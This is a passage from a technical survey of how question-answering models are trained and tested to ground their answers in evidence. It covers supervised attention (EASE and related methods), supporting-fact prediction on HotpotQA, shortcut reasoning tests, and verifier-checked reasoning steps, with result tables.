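| Attention loss on 8 weak heads | 62.5 | 53.8 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Attention loss on 8 strong heads | 69.6 | 66.2 | 48.2 | 50.5 |

The scores are F1. Training used only HotpotQA, so the gains on the other datasets show that the benefit carries over to new questions. One head rose from 119th to third in the ranking of how well heads pick out supporting passages, and most other heads in the supervised layers improved too.

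However, the baseline was weak, since Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model averaged 42.8, 5 points above the version trained on answers only. Training also changed the whole model, so the higher scores don't show that the answers now depend on the eight heads. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between one head's attention and the final output is hard to explain. Training with randomly chosen passages as targets would show how much of the gain comes from the labels.

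EASE-TTT needs no human labels. For each test question, it divides the text into chunks and measures how much each chunk helps the model predict the words of the question. The four best chunks serve as the supporting evidence and together receive 60% of the target attention. The method then trains a small set of added parameters for 15 steps and answers from the full text. These parameters affect only the queries, so they change how attention is distributed but not how the text's tokens are represented at a given layer.

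This training raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B on six tasks with long texts from 25.0 to 30.6. Training the same kind of parameters to predict random stretches of the text gave 28.7, so the attention target added about 2 points. On HotpotQA, the attention loss gave 36.6, while training the model to predict the words of the same selected chunks gave 30.5, which suggests that the chunks helped mainly as attention targets. For Llama-3.2-1B, the attention target added only 0.5 points on average, and the MuSiQue score fell from 15.4 to 13.2. The chunks may have been the wrong ones for some questions, since the method has no labels to check them against.

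Two other systems use supervised attention to select what the model can read, similar to the hard reading of 2014. *AttnComp* (2025) trains one attention layer on document relevance labels and uses it to shorten the retrieved text. If no document is relevant, the target is the instruction, so that the attention still has a target. *MSA* (2026) trains a component in each of its special attention layers to select which documents that layer can attend to. Training first gives the attention loss ten times the weight of the language loss, then reverses the ratio.

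### EASE

*Attend to Evidence* is the most thorough of these studies because it tests the labels, the training choices and the model's use of the evidence. Its baseline is DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several responses to a question about an image, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the better responses more likely. A correct guess earns the same reward as a correct answer based on the image.

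EASE adds a loss that trains attention to match boxes drawn around the image regions that support the answer. Each box becomes a smooth peak in the target, highest at the centre and low at the edges, and every box gets the same total weight regardless of size. The loss compares this target only with how the response's attention is distributed within the image, so it trains where the model attends in the image but not how much it relies on the image instead of the text.

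The loss applies only to responses with a correct final answer. During training, 47.4% of responses were correct, and 92.3% of response groups contained at least one correct response. On questions that the original model had failed in all eight trial attempts, the method still scored 3.4 points higher than DAPO, so the benefit wasn't limited to easy questions.

Labelling about 128,000 examples by machine cost roughly $48 in fees for outside models. Three master's students who had not worked on the project checked 1,000 examples. They judged 95.3% of the boxes valid and found the boxes sufficient to verify the answer in 97.8% of examples.

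EASE scored higher than DAPO on every benchmark with every model. Averaged over the eleven benchmarks, it scored 78.8 with Qwen3-VL-4B (DAPO scored 75.7), 73.4 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B (70.5) and 80.9 with Qwen3-VL-8B (78.4), gains of 2.5 to 3.1 points. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the method at a time, using Qwen3-VL-4B and three of the benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
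|---|---|
| EASE | 81.8 |
| Boxes slightly displaced in half of the examples | 81.2 |
| Loss in the opposite direction (target to model) | 81.0 |
| Only examples with several regions | 80.6 |
| Only examples with one region | 80.4 |
| No smoothing over the background | 79.8 |
| DAPO, with no attention loss | 79.6 |
| Equal weight inside each box and none outside | 79.3 |
| Loss on all responses, including wrong ones | 78.4 |
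| Boxes moved entirely off the evidence | 76.3 |
| Boxes in random places | 76.2 |

Labels in the wrong place lowered the score by more than 3 points compared with no attention loss, so the gain depends on where the boxes are. Small errors in position lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Training on all responses, or with hard-edged boxes, brought the score below DAPO's even though the boxes marked the right regions. Including wrong responses may have done harm because the loss directs attention to the evidence while the model writes something that the evidence doesn't support.

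EASE doesn't correct mistakes in how the model uses the evidence. In one geometry problem, the model identified the relevant parts of the diagram and correctly worked out one angle as 54°, but then applied a false rule about angles in a circle. In another example, it attended to the two grey boxes it had to compare but misjudged their sizes because of the blue squares around them.

### What removing the evidence showed

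The researchers next tested on 1,000 new examples whether the trained models used the evidence. In one test, they masked the labelled regions of the image. In the other, they left the image intact but set the response's attention to those regions to zero at the supervised layer and spread the removed weight over the rest of the image. As matched controls, they masked an area of the same size and shape elsewhere or removed an equal amount of attention from other regions.

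| Test | Method | Unchanged | Evidence removed | Matched control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the image | DAPO | 79.0 | 19.6 | 73.4 | 53.8 |
| Masking the image | EASE | 82.3 | 10.9 | 76.1 | 65.2 |
| Suppressing attention | DAPO | 79.0 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 2.8 |
| Suppressing attention | EASE | 82.3 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 6.1 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the gap is accuracy with the control masks minus accuracy with the evidence removed. EASE made the model depend more on the labelled regions. When these were masked, its accuracy was no better than the 12.5% it reached with the question alone. The control masks lowered accuracy by about 6 points for both methods, so the model trained with EASE wasn't simply more sensitive to missing parts of an image.

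The gaps are far smaller when attention is suppressed. EASE answered 10.9% of questions correctly with the evidence masked, but 74.4% when the evidence was visible and attention to it was suppressed at the supervised layer. Most of the necessary information could therefore reach the answer in other ways. Response tokens could attend to the evidence at other layers, and other image tokens or the question might already contain information from it. The residual path would then carry that information past the supervised layer.

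As in the invented example of a network like DMN+, the attention map shows clearly where the evidence is, but it shows poorly how that evidence reaches the answer. Someone who sees high attention on a red cylinder can't conclude that the model got the colour through that layer. The figures also don't mean that the layer carries about a tenth of the information (6.1 out of 65.2), because other routes can compensate when one is blocked.

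The gap is larger for EASE (6.1 points) than for DAPO (2.8), which suggests that EASE's supervised layer contributes more. But EASE puts more attention on the evidence, so suppressing all of that attention removes more weight than it does under DAPO, which may explain part of the difference. The difference is also only 3.3 points, or 33 questions in 1,000. Removing the same amount of attention from both models would be a fairer comparison. Blocking the evidence at every layer, as Allchin did with stored records, would show how much of the answer depends on attention at all.

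### Why irrelevant labels once worked as well

The poor results with misplaced boxes contrast with an earlier finding about systems that answer questions about images. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested HINT and SCR, two methods that use human labels for relevant image regions. They then retrained the systems with irrelevant or random regions in place of the labels.

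The table shows accuracy on two datasets, measured on questions not used in training. The common answers to each type of question stay the same between training and testing in VQAv2 but differ in VQA-CPv2, so a system that has memorised the usual answers does badly on VQA-CPv2.

| Labelled regions | HINT, usual answers change | HINT, usual answers stay | SCR, usual answers change | SCR, usual answers stay |
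|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 40.1 | 64.4 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 61.3 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 60.3 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| Random | 48.1 | 59.5 | 49.1 | 61.4 |

When the usual answers in the test differed from those in training, any labels raised accuracy by 8 or 9 points. Shrestha and colleagues explain this as regularisation. The extra loss kept the systems from fitting the training data too closely, which helped because the usual training answers were misleading on the test. Accuracy on the training questions fell by at least 8 points, which supports this explanation. Training with a loss that used no regions, and only pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, gave 48.9% accuracy.

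The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement with EASE. A system can score higher on VQA-CPv2 by forgetting some of what it learned in training, so even a meaningless loss can help. Forgetting has no such benefit on the EASE benchmarks, where a misleading loss did harm. HINT partly fits this pattern on VQAv2, where forgetting doesn't help either. Relevant labels lowered its score less than irrelevant or random ones, though all of them scored below the system without labels. SCR fits less well, because random regions did as well as relevant ones.

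The methods also differ in that HINT and SCR act on gradients, whereas EASE acts on attention weights. After training on relevant regions, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. These shares are low given that gradients might be expected to be the better target, since they are closer to what the answer depends on. If the relevant labels barely changed which regions mattered, it is not surprising that irrelevant labels worked as well.

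Another possible reason is that the older systems' input often lacked the evidence. They received a list of objects from a separate detector instead of the image itself. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, checked such lists for a different dataset, GQA, and found that only 30% of training questions had all the relevant objects correctly described. Matching labels to objects by position alone marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of these also matched in content.

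They then added the missing objects to the training data and tested a simple form of attention supervision. On test questions with unfamiliar answer patterns and complete object lists, accuracy rose from 62.5% without attention supervision to 64.0% with labels matched by position, and to 66.2% with labels that also matched in content. With the original, incomplete training data, the same method had slightly lowered accuracy, from 55.9% to 55.3%. A system can't learn from labels to use evidence that is missing from its input. The "relevant" labels in the older experiments may also have been partly wrong for many questions.

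EASE differs from the older methods in all these respects, and it also uses stronger models and is restricted to correct responses, so the studies don't show which difference matters most. Its controls also don't rule out regularisation as part of the explanation. Random boxes direct attention to the wrong places, and the harm from this could hide a small general benefit of an extra loss. A target spread evenly over the whole image would be a useful control, because it would constrain attention without directing it to any particular place.

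## Predicting supporting facts as a separate output

Most transformer systems for multi-step questions use labelled supporting facts to train a separate evidence output, which predicts the sentences that support the answer, and leave attention unsupervised. Much as with well-supervised attention, the reader gets an answer and a few sentences to check it against. The designer doesn't have to choose which layers, heads or tokens to supervise, because the evidence output makes one prediction per sentence. Whether the predicted sentences explain the answer depends on how the designer connects the evidence output to the answer output.

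### Answer and evidence side by side

Yang and colleagues released HotpotQA with a model whose layout many later systems kept. It was a recurrent network with attention, not yet a transformer, and it works like this:

1. The network reads the question and ten paragraphs (the two behind the question and eight distractors) and computes a vector for every word.
2. For each sentence, a linear classifier takes the vectors at the first and last positions and predicts the probability that the sentence is a supporting fact.
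3. The answer part uses the same shared vectors to choose between "yes", "no" and a stretch of text, and to find where that stretch starts and ends.
4. Training reduces the answer loss and the evidence loss together.

The labels can improve the answer by changing what the shared vectors contain, but nothing in the model requires the answer to come from the sentences it predicts as supporting facts.

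The table shows F1 scores on held-out questions.

| Input | Supporting-fact labels in training | Answer | Evidence | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paragraphs | yes | 58.3 | 66.7 | 40.9 |
| Ten paragraphs | no | 56.2 | none | none |
| Ten paragraphs found by searching Wikipedia | yes | 34.4 | 41.0 | 17.7 |

Without the labels, nothing trains the evidence output, so the second row has only an answer score. Training with the labels raised that score by 2.1 points. The network scored 67.0 when it was given only the supporting facts, so perfect selection would have raised the score by nearly 11 points, about five times the gain from the labels. Yang and colleagues think their way of using the labels was probably not the best.

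The joint score rewards a model for getting both outputs right on the same question. It multiplies the two precisions (how much of what the model returned is right) and the two recalls (how much of what it should have returned is there):

P = P(answer) × P(evidence)

R = R(answer) × R(evidence)

joint F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One HotpotQA question asks for the area of the desert surrounding the town of Ghanzi. The answer is "900000 km²". One supporting fact places Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert, and the other gives the desert's area. Suppose a model answers "900000" and lists the fact about Ghanzi's location and an irrelevant sentence about the town's size. The answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, because one of its two words is missing. The evidence has a precision and a recall of 0.5. Multiplying the two precisions gives a joint precision of 0.5, and multiplying the two recalls gives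 a joint recall of 0.25, so the joint F1 is 0.33. With the full answer, the joint F1 would be 0.5.

Yang and colleagues also report exact-match scores, which show that the two outputs are only weakly related. Their network got the answer exactly right on 44.4% of questions, the list of supporting sentences on 22.0%, and both on 11.6%. The answer was therefore right 53% of the time when the list was exactly right and 42% of the time when it was not. Some of the lists counted as wrong will be reasonable, since people often disagree about exactly which sentences belong, but a perfect list would have given readers little extra reason to trust the answer.

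### Selecting first, then answering

The other design makes the model answer from its own list. Nishida, Nishida and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension*, built such a system from two copies of BERT:

1. One BERT model reads the question and two paragraphs, and gives each sentence a probability of being a supporting fact.
2. The system keeps the sentences above a threshold and discards the rest.
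3. The other BERT model reads only the question and the kept sentences. It gives an answer or the label "Can Not Answer".
4. If it can't answer, the system adds the next most probable sentence and tries again, up to a limit of five sentences.

This design repeats the hard reading of 2014, with transformers in place of the scoring functions. As in 2014, the answering model is guaranteed to receive only the listed sentences from the passage, a guarantee the side-by-side design lacks. The answering model might still need only one of those sentences, or none, if the question gives the answer away or BERT already learned it from other text.

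Discarding sentences also has the same training problem as hard reading, since the answer error can't flow back through a yes-or-no choice. Nishida and colleagues first trained the two models separately on the labels, then together, sampling a selection each time and passing the error back through a smooth approximation of the choice. Whenever the sample missed a supporting fact, they changed the correct output to "Can Not Answer", so that the answering model wasn't rewarded for guessing from incomplete evidence. They report that the system beat a side-by-side model on a version of HotpotQA with unanswerable questions, and roughly matched earlier side-by-side systems on the original.

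Some systems only appear to select supporting facts before answering. *Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) first filters out irrelevant documents, then predicts the answer and the supporting sentences jointly from those that remain. The filter restricts the answer to the remaining documents, but the answer may still rest on a sentence in them that isn't listed as supporting.

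### Evidence that doesn't match the answer

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, examined the outputs of two side-by-side models and found two recurring faults. A model would use a fact without listing it, or list a fact that had nothing to do with its answer. Both faults appear in the Ghanzi question, where a real model gave the full answer with the faulty list described above. It scored a joint F1 of 0.5, although the list omitted the sentence with the area and the reader could not check that figure.

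One of their two remedies, the Select & Forget model, predicts the supporting facts, sets the vectors of all other sentences to zero, and answers from the remaining sentences. The other keeps the side-by-side layout and adds a penalty to the loss unless the answer and the evidence are both correct.

| Measure (%) | Side by side | Select & Forget | Side by side with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
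| Evidence F1 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 75.6 |
| Joint F1 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| Answers located outside the listed facts | 11.6 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Answers that change when up to four listed facts are removed | 77.1 | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| Answers that change when up to four other sentences are removed | 16.4 | 13.9 | 11.4 |

The removal figures show that the side-by-side model's answers depended far more on the listed facts than on other sentences, even though nothing in its layout forced them to. Both remedies strengthened this dependence but lowered the joint F1, so a leaderboard ranked by joint F1 would have put the original model first.

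Select & Forget also gives a weaker guarantee than the system of Nishida and colleagues, because information can pass between sentences before the model discards any, as it can in the dynamic memory network. This may partly explain why removing unlisted sentences still changed 13.9% of its answers, though the removal could also have changed which facts the model selected.

To test whether a tighter link helps people, Schuff and colleagues showed 40 participants 25 questions each, with one model's answers and evidence, and asked whether each answer was right. Compared with the original model, Select & Forget raised the share of correct judgements by about 9% and the penalty raised it by about 11%. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers, which seems the more important result. Those shown Select & Forget were a little too suspicious, underestimating the model's accuracy by 6.4%. Ranking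 the models by joint F1 did not predict these results well, but three models can be ranked in only six ways, so the study is weak evidence about which score to use instead.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) found similar results in a larger follow-up, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, in which 75 people rated ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. Joint F1 correlated moderately with the ratings for early systems, but barely or negatively for later ones. One would expect this decline if developers had learned to raise the score without improving the explanations. But only five people rated each system, so chance may explain some of the decline.

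### Two labelled facts, one needed

A model's answer can match the evidence perfectly without the model combining two facts, if the question doesn't require it to.

Many HotpotQA questions can be answered without all the supporting facts. One asks what people used to call the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. A model is meant to identify the animal as the bonobo from the paragraph about the reserve, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the paragraph about bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can find the answer without using the paragraph about the reserve.

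Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a BERT model that can only take such shortcuts. It reads each paragraph separately, selects a candidate answer, and scores how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score. Its answer F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the leaderboard at the time. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person or thing, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and still scored 82.1 with one of the two necessary paragraphs withheld.

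Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of these linking questions by hand:

| Why one step is or isn't enough | Share |
|---|---|
| The question needs both steps | 27% |
| The distractors are too weak, as with the bonobo | 35% |
| Part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| One sentence contains everything | 8% |
| The labelled answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

A model trained on stronger distractors can still rely on shortcuts. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that fooled their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on distractors of the same kind, its score rose to 60.1, so the model had mostly found other shortcuts.

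A single-paragraph model proves that shortcuts exist, not that ordinary models take them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test that works on any model. Their example asks, in effect, which country became independent at the start of the Cold War. One supporting fact dates the Cold War to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. The test has four steps:

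1. Delete one supporting fact and record the model's answer, its confidence and its evidence list.
2. Restore that fact, delete the other one and record the same things.
3. Keep the more confident answer, and merge the two evidence lists.
4. Score the result as if the model had produced it from the full text.

If the combined result is right, the model could have reached it without seeing both facts together, which Trivedi and colleagues call disconnected reasoning. The transformer XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points of that. A much simpler recurrent model had about as many points that disconnected reasoning could not account for, so most of XLNet's improvement over it came from better use of shortcuts.

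Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on texts that always lacked one of the two supporting facts. When its lists of predicted evidence were merged, they still scored 91.2 for finding the right paragraphs and 75.7 for the right sentences. A model can therefore learn to produce the labelled evidence by recognising each fact separately, so training on supporting-fact labels doesn't ensure that it learns the intended reasoning. Attention supervision on the same questions has the same problem, because its targets come from the same lists.

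Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model could combine the text with what it learned about 1947 in pretraining and still look disconnected on this test. Their remedy is less prone to this problem. They turned each question into three, one with sufficient text and two with a supporting fact missing, and gave credit only if the model told all three apart. The answer score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7. They later built MuSiQue, which filters out questions open to this kind of reasoning.

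### Deleting one fact from current models

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, checked whether such datasets force current language models to use every fact. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on the full text, then again with the evidence for one step deleted at a time. Their measure, the behavioral necessity rate, is how often deleting one step's evidence makes the answer wrong, among questions the model answers correctly with the full text. If a model still answers a two-step question correctly after one deletion but not after the other, that question counts as 50%. As a control, they also deleted background text of similar length.

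| Dataset | Necessity rate | Full text | Matched control | One step's evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The figures are percentages, averaged over the three models. On HotpotQA, five out of six deletions left a correct answer unchanged. The proportion was slightly lower on MuSiQue. The last two datasets address the shortcut problem by adding false chains of facts that lead to wrong answers, but about half or more of the deletions still made no difference.

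Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced the people and things in each chain with invented ones, so that a model couldn't recall the answer, and split some facts into pieces that the model has to combine. They also added complete competing chains. If the question concerns a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, for example, the text now also includes a chain that leads from a manuscript by his nephew to a different museum. The necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly.

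In a smaller comparison of 73 questions, rewriting the correct chain raised the rate from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding the competing chains raised it to 91.3%. So recall from pretraining probably explains a good part of the low rates on the older datasets, but weak competition matters about as much. Tao and colleagues note that the rate measures whether a correct answer survives a deletion, not what the model did internally. It is still the best available reason to distrust a correct answer with a correct evidence list on HotpotQA.

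Labels can also train a model to abstain when a fact is missing. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model four versions of the text for each question, from unrelated to more than sufficient, and trained it to abstain until the evidence was complete. It began answering at the right version for 80.7% of questions, against 78.1% for an existing abstention method. A model trained only on sufficient texts never abstained. Most of the benefit seems to come from including insufficient texts in training, and little from the details of the loss.

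### Evidence written in words

A current language model can report its evidence without a classifier, by citing a passage next to each statement or writing out its steps before it answers. The order again matters, because citations written after the answer can't have influenced it. Steps written before the answer can influence it, but they don't limit it the way a selected list does, because the model can still read every passage and draw on what it learned in pretraining.

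SAFE, the system of Kwon and colleagues, checks such steps as the model writes them, one at a time. In each step, the model either takes one fact from one passage, which it must name, or draws one conclusion from earlier steps. A second model, the verifier, compares the step with the passages. If it finds an error, it returns a diagnosis and an instruction for correcting the step, and the first model tries again, up to three times.

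One question is whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The model generated a step placing Lake Eden in New York and cited passage 1, but that passage is about a place called Eden. According to passage 10, Lake Eden is in Alberta. The model approved this step when checking its own work, but the trained verifier caught the mistake.

Kwon and colleagues report that SAFE raised average accuracy across five models and three datasets by 8.8 points, from 76.7% to 85.6%, compared with the same models writing steps unchecked. Having the models check their own steps improved accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it for the other four. SAFE beat the better of these two baselines for each model by 4.9 to 11.1 points, with an average gain of 7.3. For two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, the gain was about 3 points on 300 questions.

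Part of the improvement comes from the verifier supplying content. In the lake example, it told the answering model to write that Lake Eden is in Alberta. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 77.9% when the verifier only explained what was wrong and 85.4% when it only gave the instruction. Kwon and colleagues also trained the verifier, but not the answering models, on questions from the same three datasets.

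An approved step is one that the passages support, but SAFE doesn't test whether the answer depended on it. One of its side experiments suggests caution about assuming that it did, because three models still answered 44.9% of questions correctly on average with a necessary passage removed. When the verifier could request a search for the missing evidence, accuracy rose to 85.8%.

### Compared with supervised attention

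These methods can all use the same labels, but they require different amounts of computation to run and link the evidence to the answer in different ways.

| Method | Extra work per question | What the reader sees | What ties it to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised attention | none, beyond extracting the weights | weights on sentences or regions | the model reads through this attention, but also by other routes |
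| Side-by-side evidence output | one small classifier | a list of sentences | shared vectors only |
| Select, then answer | a second model, sometimes run several times | a list of sentences | the answering model can read nothing else from the text |
| Written steps with a verifier | up to about 15 model calls on average | sentences that name their passages | later steps can read earlier ones, among much else |

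SAFE needs less computation than its number of calls suggests, because storing the repeated parts of the input avoids 89% of the token processing. It still needs the most computation of the four. Supervised attention takes little computation to run but needs access to a model's weights, which rules out most commercial language models, while passage citations need only a prompt.

Written steps are the easiest of these outputs to follow and the only ones that show how the facts combine. On a bAbI path-finding question, a written step can state that a direction is reversed, which attention and evidence lists leave out. A reader or a verifier can then find the exact point where the reasoning fails.

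Selecting facts first has the strongest claim to faithfulness, provided that the answering model reads the selected text afresh. Supervised attention has no such guarantee, though EASE at least made a model depend more on the labelled image regions. No study discussed here trains the same model in all four ways and then deletes the evidence, so the ranking of the other three is uncertain. Someone who already has a language model that cites its passages can easily get the same guarantee by sending only the question and the cited passages to the model in a fresh call. If the answer changes, the citations were incomplete. If it stays the same, they may be sufficient, but on a well-known subject the model might have given that answer without any passages, so it helps to ask again without them.
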